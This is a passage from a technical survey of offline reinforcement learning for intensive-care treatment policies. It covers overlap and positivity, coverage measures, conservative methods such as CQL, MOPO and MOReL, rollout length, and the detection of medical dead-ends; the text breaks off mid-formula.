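Statisticians who estimate the effects of treatments call the same requirement *positivity*, or overlap. To compare treatments for a group of patients, there must have been a real chance of such patients receiving each one. Suppose there are only two options, treating and not treating, and let e(x) be the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, distinguish the basic condition, 0 < e(x) < 1, from a strict one,

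η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η,

where η is a fixed number such as 0.1. The strict version matters in practice. A chance of one in a million satisfies the basic condition, but 17,000 patients will almost certainly include no examples.

Evaluating a single policy requires less coverage. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* that only the treatments the policy might choose need a probability above the threshold. A sepsis policy that never recommends the highest vasopressor dose can be evaluated without records of that dose. A search for a policy may include any dose, so it requires records of every dose or a way to rule out those without records.

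Positivity can fail for two reasons, which *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) calls structural and practical. In a structural failure, some patients could never receive the treatment. A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs, which guidelines rule out for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. In a practical failure, patients could have received the treatment, but none in the data happened to. Collecting more records can fill only practical gaps. Structural gaps often exist for a good medical reason, so doctors should review a gap before anyone tries to fill it.

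Researchers often do not check for positivity violations. Smit and colleagues reviewed 79 intensive-care studies of treatments that change over time, 31 of which used reinforcement learning. Of the 79 studies, 54 did not mention positivity, and only 20 reported looking for violations. The reinforcement learning studies were generally worse than the others at stating their causal assumptions. Skipping the positivity check is hard to excuse because researchers can do it with the data they already have, whereas they cannot use those data to verify that no confounder is missing.

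### Counts and estimated probabilities

Whether a treatment meets a minimum visit count C(s, a), like the AI Clinician's cut-off of five, depends on how researchers group patients into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. Visit counts are calculated from the same kind of grouping, so a different starting point could also change which doses meet the minimum.

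Counting records can also overstate the evidence, since one patient may stay in the same state for many time steps. Forty records might come from only six patients, so counting patients is safer.

A second approach avoids grouping by training a classifier to predict the clinicians' choice from the patient's measurements. Researchers treat a dose as covered if its estimated probability is above a threshold ε. For example, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) keeps people with more than a 1% chance of receiving either treatment. But a classifier returns a probability for any patient, even one unlike those in the records. A classifier trained only on adults' records might give a six-year-old a 30% chance of receiving a vasopressor.

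Oberst and colleagues require a patient to lie in the smallest region that contains a chosen share of all recorded patients, such as 95%, and require every treatment under comparison to have an estimated probability above a threshold ε for that patient. Their program, OverRule, generates artificial patients spread evenly over all possible measurements. It then finds the region by looking for short rules that include enough of the real patients and as few of the artificial ones as possible. A resulting rule might be "age over 40 and lactate below 4", which a doctor can check against experience. Simple rules can only approximate the true region, so they will sometimes include patients who should be excluded.

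### Density, distance and trained boundaries

Other measures score the state and treatment together. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, studied 379 patients with a small pump supporting a failing heart. The policy chooses one of eight support levels and should lower them as the patient recovers. To measure coverage they used a kernel density estimate,

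p(s, a) = (1/N) Σ K_h((s, a) − (sᵢ, aᵢ)),

where the sum runs over N recorded combinations. The kernel K_h is large for records close to the one in question and fades with distance, at a rate that the bandwidth h controls. In practice they used only the 100 nearest records. A combination counts as poorly covered when log p(s, a) falls below a threshold τ.

A very small bandwidth makes every new patient look unfamiliar, while a very large one hides the gaps in the records. The estimation method also matters. When Tumay and colleagues replaced the kernel estimate with a neural network, the resulting policy's reward in their simulator fell from 0.687 to 0.516.

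A joint density can also make an unusual treatment hard to detect. The state here has 12 measurements at six points in time, or 72 numbers, and the pump level adds only one more. Unless researchers give that number extra weight, a large change in treatment may hardly alter the score. The 100 nearest records could also come from just two or three people, since the average patient's data cover 65.5 hours.

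The distance to the nearest records is easier to picture. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses the average distance to the ten closest,

U(s, a) = (1/10) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φⱼ‖,

where φ lists the patient's measurements and the treatment as one row of numbers. A doctor can look up those ten records and judge whether they are really similar. The weakness is in the distance itself. Wanjari puts the measurements on a common scale, which makes an ordinary difference in age count as much as an ordinary difference in lactate, although lactate may matter far more to the decision. The treatment keeps its original units, so the choice of units affects which records are nearest.

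Another option is to draw a boundary around the data. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of severe sepsis, describes a test based on the convex hull, the shape a rubber band makes around a set of pins. If a treated patient lies inside the hull of the untreated patients, researchers can estimate what would have happened without treatment by interpolating between known cases. Few patients pass this test when there are many variables. A hull can also include regions with no data. For example, if some patients received a very low dose and others a very high one, the hull includes the doses in between even if nobody received them.

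A trained boundary can follow the data more closely. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, define theirs by a polynomial,

q(x) = e(x)ᵀ P e(x) ≤ 1,

where x is a state with its treatment and e(x) lists the powers and products of its values up to a chosen degree. Training adjusts the matrix P to make the region as small as possible while leaving at most a set share of the records outside. With degree 1 the region is an ellipse (in two dimensions), and higher degrees let it bend. The polynomial is convenient for proofs, but Yan and colleagues used a kernel-based approximation in practice because it is easier to run on large data.

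A boundary only shows whether a patient falls inside the region, so it doesn't distinguish a patient just inside the edge from one surrounded by thousands of others. The smallest region also tends to exclude the most unusual patients, and in intensive care many of those are the sickest.

### Disagreement among simulators

Researchers can also fit several simulators to the same records, each from a different random start or a different random sample of the patients. Where data are plentiful the predictions should be close together, and where data are thin they should spread out. If simulator m predicts a mean μ_m and a spread σ_m, the total variance of the M predictions is

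(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is natural variability, the differences between patients that would remain however many records there were. The second is the disagreement.

Tumay and colleagues criticise earlier methods for mixing uncertainty due to scarce records with variation between patients, which makes the program avoid well-understood treatments when patients respond to them differently. Suppose 100 patients in one state received a dose, and their later blood pressures had a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. In another state only four received it, with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. If the simulators are fitted to random samples of patients, their means will differ by about 20/√100 = 2 mmHg in the first state and 4/√4 = 2 mmHg in the second, so the disagreement is the same despite the difference in records. A score based on total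 variance is far worse, since it gives about 20 mmHg for the state with 100 patients and 4.5 mmHg for the state with four.

The disagreement alone is a fair guide to how precisely the average is known, but that precision is the same in both states, so even the disagreement alone does not measure coverage. Records from four patients contain little information about rare complications, and the simulators' estimate of the spread is also unreliable.

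Simulators can also agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose the records show blood pressure rising with fluid up to a moderate dose and contain no higher doses. Five networks may all predict that it keeps rising, even at a dose that would fill the patient's lungs with fluid, because they share a design and were trained on the same records. Confounding has the same effect at doses the records do cover, and adding more records only makes the simulators agree more closely on the wrong answer.

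### How extra variables thin the records

All of these measures get worse as the state includes more variables. The simplest case is a grid of yes/no variables, such as whether the patient has a fever or is on a ventilator. Ten variables make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and twenty make more than a million. This is how 17,000 patients would spread out if each counted once and all cells were equally common:

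| Yes/no variables | Cells | Patients per cell | Patients per cell for each of 25 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 531 | 21 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

With twenty variables, at least 98% of the cells in the table are empty. But real patients cluster around common combinations of values, and many other combinations hardly ever occur, so the records cover common kinds of patient better than the share of empty cells suggests, and unusual kinds worse.

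D'Amour and colleagues describe a further problem that more patients would not solve. The more researchers know about a patient, the better they can predict what the doctor did, and a perfectly predictable choice leaves nothing to compare. If half of the patients receive a treatment and strict overlap holds, the treated and untreated groups can differ on p variables by an average of at most

√(‖Σ‖ × B / p), with B = 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4.

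Here ‖Σ‖ measures how strongly the variables move together. It equals 1 for unrelated variables measured in standard deviations. In that case, with η = 0.1, the groups can differ by an average of at most 0.84 standard deviations on 10 variables, 0.27 on 100 and 0.08 on 1,000. Doctors give vasopressors to sicker patients, who differ from the others in many ways, so with enough variables some patients must have less than a 10% chance of one option. The limit is looser when most variables reflect a few underlying factors, as they probably do in intensive care, where many measurements follow the severity of the illness.

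Another of their results shows that the more predictable the treatment is, the fewer patients can have real alternatives. If the best possible classifier predicts the treatment correctly with probability A, then at most a fraction (1 − A)/η of patients have at least a probability η of receiving each option. With η = 0.1, that is at most half of patients when accuracy is 95%, and at most a tenth when it is 99%.

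Removing variables improves these numbers, but a removed variable that affected both treatment and outcome becomes a hidden confounder. Chang and Kuo's five-variable ventilator simulator has this weakness. The safest variables to remove are those that influence the treatment and have no other link to the outcome. The doctor on duty might be such a variable, if all the doctors are equally skilled. D'Amour and colleagues also note that if doctors base their decision on only a few of the variables, overlap on those few is enough.

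### Choosing a cut-off

Researchers have no common standard for how much coverage is enough. Wanjari sets the threshold so that only the closest 30% of the records count as fully safe, so 70% of the clinicians' own decisions do not. Tumay and colleagues chose the 35th percentile of density for their real patients and the 20th for simulated data. A percentile is easy to set, but the same share of records will count as poorly covered whether the data are good or bad.

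It makes more sense to base the minimum number of patients on the error that doctors could accept. The standard error of a survival rate p estimated from n patients is √(p(1 − p)/n). If about 80% survive, a minimum of 5 patients allows a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, a minimum of 20 allows 9, and a minimum of 64 allows 5. A learner that picks the highest of 25 such estimates needs even more patients for each one.

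To set a cut-off for density or distance, researchers can group held-out patients' decisions by how well the records cover them and measure the simulator's error in each group. They then set the cut-off where the error becomes too large, for example more than 5 mmHg when predicting blood pressure. The held-out set has to consist of whole patients, because if half of someone's stay is in the training data, the other half will resemble it and the cut-off will be too lenient for new patients.

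Researchers can check the boundary by measuring the share of held-out decisions that fall outside it. If they meant to exclude 5% and it excludes 20% of decisions for new patients, it fits the training patients too closely. Tumay and colleagues chose their higher percentile for real patients because the training and validation data differed in this way.

Held-out records can't show whether the measure detects treatments that nobody gave. To test this, researchers can remove every record of one dose in one kind of patient, refit the measure and check whether it now classifies that dose as uncovered for those patients. If it doesn't, it will probably miss naturally occurring gaps of similar size in the records.

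### Coverage by severity and patient group

An average can hide the patients for whom coverage is worst. Suppose 90% of patients are moderately ill and 10% are severely ill. If the records cover 95% of a policy's recommendations for the first group but only 30% for the second, overall coverage is still 88.5%.

Gaps in the records seem to be concentrated among the sickest patients. The sepsis records used by Gottesman and colleagues included almost no untreated patients who were severely ill, and Tumay and colleagues found few records of unstable patients on low pump support, where a mistake could be especially dangerous.

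Coverage should therefore be reported separately for each level of severity, and also by age, sex, ethnicity and hospital. For a group g with n recorded decisions, a suitable figure is

coverage of π in g = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) × 1[(sᵢ, a) is covered],

where the last factor is 1 if the combination passes the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. The formula uses the new policy's choices. The clinicians' own choices would give a flattering result, since each of them appears in the records at least once. The number of patients in each group belongs next to the figure, because 90% coverage in a group of 12 people means very little.

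Checking coverage only in groups chosen in advance may miss gaps. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) describes PoRT, an algorithm that searches for poorly covered groups by repeatedly splitting patients with yes/no questions about their characteristics. It could find, for instance, that patients over 80 with kidney failure almost never received a high fluid dose, even though coverage looked adequate for older patients and for kidney patients separately.

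Coverage figures based on recorded states leave out new states that a policy would lead to. A slightly unusual dose at each step can lead a simulated patient to a condition that no recorded patient had, so researchers should repeat the calculation on the states the policy reaches in the simulator.

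## Ways to keep the learner within the covered region

Once researchers can measure coverage, they have to decide how it should affect the learner's choices. They can remove poorly covered treatments from the list of options, or keep them on the list with a lower score. Suppose the records for one patient state contain three treatments:

| Treatment | Survived | Survival rate | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 2 |
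|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 of 400 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| B | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 | −0.41 |

An unrestricted learner picks C because both patients who received it survived. If researchers require at least 20 patients per treatment, they exclude C and the learner picks B. The last two columns keep all three treatments but subtract λ/√n from each survival rate, where n is the number of patients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 the learner picks B, and with λ at 2 it picks A. Scoring poorly covered choices below their predicted value is called *pessimism*.

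Almost everyone would agree that C is a poor choice, but choosing between A and B is harder. B's lead of five percentage points has a standard error of about 3.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The square root makes the penalty shrink at the same rate as the standard error. A λ of 0.5 subtracts about one and a half standard errors from each rate, and a λ of 2 subtracts about six, which is very cautious. The learner switches from B to A when λ passes 1. A minimum count above 100 would have the same effect, so under either rule the recommended treatment can depend on a number a researcher chose.

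### Excluding rare treatments

ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive-care unit that Choudhary and colleagues built from MIMIC-III, sets a minimum number of times a treatment must appear in the data for a given state. They largely followed the AI Clinician's method but raised the minimum from 5 to 20 and removed states where no treatment met it. Including extra states for survival, death and the end of the simulation, the final version has 716 states and 25 treatments, or 17,900 combinations.

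The excluded combinations still needed transition probabilities, because many standard learning programs expect the same 25 options in every state. One solution would have been to make every excluded treatment kill the patient. Choudhary and colleagues rejected this because a program could then raise its score a great deal just by learning which options to avoid, and the results would say little about how well it chose among real treatments. They gave each excluded treatment the average effect of the permitted ones:

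T(s′|s, a) = (1/m) Σ T(s′|s, a′),

where the sum runs over the m permitted treatments a′ in state s. Choosing an excluded dose therefore has the same effect as picking a permitted dose at random. If a state has two permitted doses, with survival rates of 85% and 90%, every excluded dose scores 87.5%. An average can never beat the best of the values in it, so the best policy has no need for excluded doses.

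Random treatment does well in the simulator because the simulator replaces every reckless choice with one that doctors made fairly often. A policy that picks among all 25 doses at random achieves 78% survival, the same as the policy estimated from the clinicians' decisions, while the best possible policy achieves 88%. With the lower cut-off of 5, random choice achieves only 74%, probably because the permitted list then includes more unusual doses. The 78% figure is not evidence that dosing makes no difference to real patients.

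The averaging rule could cause trouble if anyone used a policy from the simulator on real patients. A program that has not finished learning may settle on an excluded dose because that dose scores reasonably well. The simulated patient then receives a permitted dose, but a real patient would receive the excluded one, which clinicians hardly ever gave. Choudhary and colleagues publish the permitted treatments for each state, so a researcher can remove the others from the program's options.

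They also built 30 versions with different random starting points for grouping patients, and found no significant differences in the versions' overall properties. This is compatible with Gottesman and colleagues' finding that regrouping patients changed most of a policy's treatment choices, because two simulators can have the same best survival rate but reach it with different doses.

### Restricting treatments without a table

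Counting requires a table of states, so continuous measurements require other ways to restrict treatments. Many of these methods learn directly from recorded transitions and need no patient simulator.

*Batch-constrained Q-learning*, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. The version for a fixed list of treatments permits a treatment only if

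π_b(a|s) / max π_b(a′|s) ≥ τ,

where the maximum is the probability of the clinicians' most common choice. The Q-learning update then takes its maximum over the permitted treatments only. In the example, B was a quarter as common as A, and C was 0.5% as common. A threshold τ of 0.3 leaves only A, while a threshold of 0.2 also admits B. The rule depends on proportions and not on the amount of evidence, so it would treat A and B exactly the same if four patients had received A and one had received B.

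*Conservative Q-learning* keeps every treatment on the list and lowers the scores of those that the records do not support. While the program fits its values to the records, it also tries to keep the following term small:

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)].

The sum runs over all treatments, a_rec is the treatment that the patient received, and α sets the strength. The first part grows when any treatment has a high score, so making it smaller pushes high scores down. The second part pushes the scores of recorded treatments up. The net push on a treatment is its share of the sum minus its share of the records. If the program starts from the survival rates in the example, these are the pushes:

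| Treatment | Share of the sum | Share of the records | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.80 | Up by 0.49 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.20 | Down by 0.13 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.004 | Down by 0.36 |

The ordinary part of training pulls each score back towards the recorded outcomes, strongly for A, which has 400 patients, and very weakly for C, which has two. A small α is therefore enough to push C's score down, and with a larger α, A also scores higher than B.

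Wanjari describes conservative Q-learning as the standard for safety in offline learning, but says it takes a lot of computation because the program has to sample unseen actions at every training step. This matters less with 25 doses, because the program can sum over all of them instead of sampling. Implicit Q-learning needs less computation and never evaluates unrecorded treatments. It learns from the recorded ones with a form of regression that gives more weight to better-than-average results.

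### How covered treatments lead to uncovered states

A policy that only chooses covered treatments can still take patients into conditions the records do not contain. Suppose clinicians gave a litre of fluid to 10% of patients in a certain condition at every step. A policy that always gives a litre makes a well-covered choice each time. But if the clinicians' decisions were independent, only one patient in 100,000 would receive five litres in a row, and a database of 17,000 patients probably has no such case.

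Patients can also leave the covered region by chance. If each covered treatment has a 5% risk of leading to an uncovered state, about 40% of courses (0.95¹⁸) stay inside the region for 18 four-hour steps, or three days. To keep 90% of courses inside, the risk per step would have to be below 0.6%.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, criticise methods without a simulator because they estimate the error for unfamiliar actions only in states that already appear in the data. With a simulator, a program can follow a policy forward, find that a treatment leads to unfamiliar states several steps later, and lower that treatment's score now. Yu and colleagues also want the learner to be able to go beyond the data when the likely gain justifies the risk, because the people who produced the data may not have made the best choices.

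### Ending a run in unknown territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest limit on states, which is to stop the simulation and give a bad score as soon as the learner leaves the region covered by the data. The program checks every step of a *rollout* (a sequence of steps generated by running a policy in the simulator) before it simulates the result.

The researchers first train four neural networks on the same data from different random starts. For a given state and action, the program computes the largest distance between any two of the four predictions,

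disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

If this disagreement is below a threshold, the combination counts as known and the rollout continues. If it is above the threshold, the simulated system moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns a reward of −κ. The learner looks for the best policy in this altered simulator. Kidambi and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour.

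MOReL formally defines a combination as known only if the simulator's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be within a distance α of the true ones. Nobody can guarantee this for a neural network trained on hospital records, so MOReL relies on disagreement between networks instead. This measure, like all others of its kind, can miss errors that the networks share, because they may agree on them.

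Using MOReL for patients would require deciding how bad HALT should be compared with death, a decision that doesn't arise with robots. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, a total of 0 for HALT treats every unknown as fatal. The AI Clinician's rewards were +100 for survival and −100 for death, so a total of 0 for HALT would be halfway between them. Whenever a patient's predicted chance of survival fell below about 50%, the learner could then raise its score by steering the patient into unknown territory. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a refinement of MOReL, ends the rollout with a reward of zero and no further penalty, so using it with the AI Clinician's rewards would require shifting the scale first.

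If HALT is scored much worse than death, the learner may choose a treatment after which patients die in familiar ways over one that keeps them alive in an unfamiliar condition. Scoring HALT the same as death seems the most defensible choice for a hospital, though it does little to discourage the learner from taking risks with patients who are very likely to die anyway.

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots that hop, run or walk. They made five datasets for each robot, each with a million recorded steps. MOReL had the highest score on 12 of the 20 datasets. A version without the HALT state, tested on some of the data, often matched earlier methods, but its performance could drop sharply after a few hundred rounds of training. This suggests *model exploitation*, in which the policy scores well by steering into the simulator's errors. With the HALT state, learning was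 much steadier, and the score in the altered simulator never substantially exceeded the score on the actual task.

MOReL's performance depended heavily on the quality of the data. With the four-legged robot, it scored 3,663 when the records came from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 when they came from random movements. Kidambi and colleagues measured these scores by running each finished policy on the robot's true task, but a similar test is impossible with septic patients.

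### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu and colleagues published MOPO in the same month as MOReL. MOPO lets a rollout continue through poorly known territory but charges for it:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is an estimate of how wrong the simulator may be, and λ sets how much each unit of u reduces the reward. MOPO trains a group of networks, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and sets u to the largest predicted spread. At each simulated step, it picks one network at random, draws the next state from that network's prediction, subtracts the penalty λu from the reward and stores the result. It then trains the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.

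Yu and colleagues proved that the penalised return cannot exceed the true return if u is never smaller than the simulator's real error and λ is large enough. But they could not ensure these conditions for a neural network, so they left λ for the user to choose.

A gradual penalty has an advantage over a fixed boundary because, as Yu and colleagues note, a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to the covered region. Suppose a treatment takes the patient through one poorly covered step with u = 0.1, followed by a 95% chance of survival, while a well-covered alternative has an 80% chance. With λ at 1, the first treatment scores 0.85 and is preferred. MOReL, which uses a fixed boundary, might end the rollout at the uncertain step and never count the recovery.

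But penalties add up over a stay, which could distort treatment policies. Suppose survival earns a reward of 1, death earns 0, and each step in an unusual condition subtracts 0.05. A policy that takes a patient through 20 such steps to recovery then scores 0, the same as a policy under which the patient dies immediately. To prevent this, researchers who adapt MOPO for patients could limit the total penalty per stay or set λ low enough that survival always scores higher than death.

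In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty's benefit depended on how much the task differed from the behavior in the data. They trained a simulated cheetah to jump, using only records of it running, and a four-legged robot to run at an angle of 30 degrees, using only records of it running straight ahead. They also tested the cheetah on its usual running task.

| Task | With penalty | Without penalty | Best recorded run |
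|---|---|---|---|
| Running, mixed-quality data | 6,406 | 6,409 | Not given |
| Jumping | 4,017 | −981 | 1,809 |
| Running at an angle | 2,531 | 19 | 2,312 |

The penalty made no difference on the familiar task but was essential on the two new ones. With it, both robots did better than anything in their records. But the four-legged robot only came close to the best recorded run at 45 degrees, and it failed at 60 and 90. By analogy, a treatment policy could improve on recorded care by combining familiar decisions in new ways, but not by introducing a completely different treatment.

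MOPO sometimes performs much worse than the people or programs that produced the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that it often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the data contain expert behaviour. In an extreme case from Yu and colleagues' own results, on data for a hopping robot that included expert runs, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while a program that copied the data scored 112. The earlier method that MOPO extends, which has no penalty, scored 56. The penalty may have lowered MOPO's score, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Hospital records also come from experts, so it is worth comparing any treatment policy with simple imitation.

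Later methods have changed MOPO's measure of uncertainty more than its formula. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually penalise disagreement between the networks' means instead of the predicted spread, because the spread also includes natural variation between patients. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the two measures performed about equally well on the standard tasks, but the predicted spread did better on jumping and on running at an angle. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with a different learning algorithm and uses the combination on real robots.

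Wanjari replaces u with the distance to the ten nearest records and uses the penalty without a simulator. Beyond the closest 30% of recorded decisions, the penalty rises faster than the distance because the weight λ also grows as the records become sparser. The method takes little compute because all the penalties can be calculated before training. However, the penalties apply only to decisions in the records, so they can discourage the learner from repeating a doctor's unusual choice but cannot penalize a new policy for entering states that no patient reached.

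On sepsis records, Wanjari's policy agreed with clinicians' choices 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the same method without the penalty. Near the end of the stay, agreement was 86% with the penalty and 75% without it. It is hard to conclude much from these figures because agreement with clinicians does not show whether more patients would survive.

### Capping visits outside the records

A penalty has no natural unit, so doctors would find it hard to say whether λ should be 0.5 or 2. They may find it easier to say how often a policy may leave the covered region. Researchers can turn such a limit into a constraint and look for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy

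E[Σ 1((s_t, a_t) is out-of-distribution)] ≤ b.

A state, or a state paired with a treatment, is *out-of-distribution* if it appears rarely or never in the records. The sum counts the out-of-distribution steps in a stay, and b is the permitted average of that count. Yan and colleagues add this kind of constraint to their trained boundary, alongside separate limits on medical safety.

One common way to enforce a cap is to adjust a penalty automatically. The program runs the current policy in the simulator, counts the visits and updates the price of a visit:

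λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average visits − b)),

where η sets the size of each adjustment. If the policy averages 0.5 visits per stay and the cap is 0.2, the price goes up. If the average falls below the cap, the price comes down. After many rounds the price should settle at about the level that just meets the cap, and nobody has to guess λ in advance.

A cap on the average can still allow serious problems for a few patients. A cap of 0.2 visits per stay allows one visit for every fifth patient, but it also allows ten visits for every fiftieth. If those patients are the most severely ill, the policy makes its riskiest decisions for the people least able to survive a mistake. Separate caps for each level of severity would prevent this, although a cap for a small group is harder to estimate. The cap also depends on the simulator to predict how patients' conditions will change. If the simulator wrongly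 predicts that patients will stay in familiar conditions, the policy will meet the cap in training but exceed it in use.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

Short rollouts can reduce drift without any measure of coverage. MOPO also uses them, following an earlier method, model-based policy optimisation. The program picks a recorded state at random, for example a real patient 20 hours into a stay. It lets the policy choose a dose, simulates the next four hours, and repeats this for a small number of steps. Then it starts again from another recorded patient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the recorded states as anchors, since every simulated path starts from real data.

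The best length is a compromise. In the survey's account of the theory, the possible error has roughly the form

A × γᵏ + B × k.

One part of the error comes from the difference between the new policy and the recorded behaviour, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The other comes from inaccuracies in the simulator and grows with every step. If the simulator is accurate enough, some simulation is better than none, but the best rollout length may be very short. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with rollouts of one to five steps, in which performance on most tasks peaked at one or two.

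For sepsis, very short rollouts have an obvious drawback. The reward comes at the end of the stay, and an average stay in the MIMIC-III data lasts about 13 steps. A two-step rollout from a random point in a stay reaches the end only about 15% of the time. In the other cases the program has to complete the score with its own estimate of what follows:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Q(s₂, a₂).

Both rewards are zero, so the score depends entirely on Q, the part of the program most likely to overestimate the value of an unfamiliar choice.

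*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how short rollouts can make learning break down. Some states appear only as the last step of a rollout. The program uses their values to score earlier decisions but never corrects those values, because no rollout starts from or passes through these states. If one of the values is too high by chance, treatments leading to that state score well and the learner begins to favor them. In the experiments, this happened even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned one. A better patient simulator would therefore not remove the problem, and short rollouts need some other protection against inflated values.

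Newer methods are meant to make long rollouts safe. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) trains a simulator to predict the result of several actions at once, so it makes fewer predictions and has fewer chances to add errors. Its rollouts can run for more than 100 steps. A hospital version might predict a patient's state a day ahead from six planned doses, covering three days with three predictions instead of 18. But with 25 possible treatments at each of six steps, there are about 244 million possible sequences. Most would have no match in the records, so the simulator would have to rely heavily on similarities between sequences.

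Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question both short rollouts and penalties. Their program simulates until the networks' disagreement passes a threshold, which they set from the disagreement found within the recorded data. It then stops and uses an estimated value for the rest of the score, where MOReL would give a bad score. Rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps, so discounting reduced the weight of that final estimate. With γ at 0.99, the weight is 0.98 after two steps and 0.13 after 200. On 33 datasets, mostly of simulated robots, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new best results on seven.

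Ni and colleagues illustrate their objection to penalties with a choice between two options. The data contain only one of them, which gives a reward half the time. The predictions of networks trained on these data differ about ten times as much for the untried option, so a large enough penalty on this disagreement makes the learner choose the familiar option forever, even if the untried one is far better. Their program briefly tries the untried option when it goes into use and keeps choosing it if it does well.

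In a hospital, trying unknown options once the method is in use would mean experimenting on patients, which offline learning is meant to avoid. The method also had its clearest advantage on poor-quality data. Trained doctors made the decisions in hospital records, so a cautious method probably gives up less there than in the two-option example. Stopping a rollout when uncertainty gets too high does not depend on trying unknown options, so researchers could do this in a patient simulator and still restrict the final policy.

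### Learning which treatments to avoid

All of these methods look for the best treatment. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) instead use the records to find treatments to avoid. They argue that advising against a treatment requires only good evidence that it tends to end badly, whereas recommending the best one requires knowing how all the alternatives would turn out.

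"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" defines a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does. Two value functions, both trained without discounting, are used to find these states. The first, Q_D, gives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. Its negative, −Q_D(s, a), is the probability that the patient will die after treatment a, given the best possible care from then on. In a dead-end, this probability is 1 for every treatment. The second, Q_R, gives a reward of 1 when a patient recovers and serves as a check on the first.

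Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often any policy may choose a treatment:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If death is at least 80% likely after a treatment, even with the best later care, a policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. The policy cannot choose a treatment that makes death certain.

They applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died, and held back a fifth of the patients for testing. Deaths were rare, so they added the last recorded steps of patients who died to every training batch. They judged whether a state was dangerous by the median value across the 25 treatments, because the highest value would often belong to a treatment with few records and a large error.

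The method red-flagged a state or treatment if it estimated the chance of death to be above 25% and the chance of recovery to be below 75%. It flagged more than 12% of the treatments that patients received in the day before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Almost a third of the patients who died stayed red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

These results show that the flags identify patients in serious danger. They are much weaker evidence that the patients had reached dead-ends, since a 25% risk of death is far from certainty. Fatemi and colleagues warn against taking a flag literally or using one to deny treatment. The results also do not show that the flagged treatments caused the deaths, since the sickest patients tend to receive the most aggressive treatments.

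Fatemi and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Among 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first flag, those who later died and those who survived had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure before the flag. The estimates started to fall four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments patients received scored well below the best five of the 25. But the same two networks produced the treatment scores and the flags, so an error in them could affect both. The patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings.

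The method also cannot replace a limit based on coverage. In the three-treatment example, nobody who received C died, so the estimated risk is zero and the rule would let a policy choose C every time. Fatemi and colleagues trained their networks with a standard algorithm that has no special protection against overrating rare treatments, and they expect newer offline methods to improve the results. A researcher could use both kinds of limit, first removing treatments with too few records and then restricting those associated with death in the remaining records.

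## Why staying within the records limits harm, and what experiments show

Keeping a policy within the region the records cover protects patients only if the simulator is accurate there. A short proof gives a strict requirement for that accuracy.

### How small errors add up over a stay

A common measure of a simulator's error at one step is the *total variation distance* between its predicted probabilities T̂ and the true ones T,

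e(s, a) = ½ Σ |T̂(s′|s, a) − T(s′|s, a)|,

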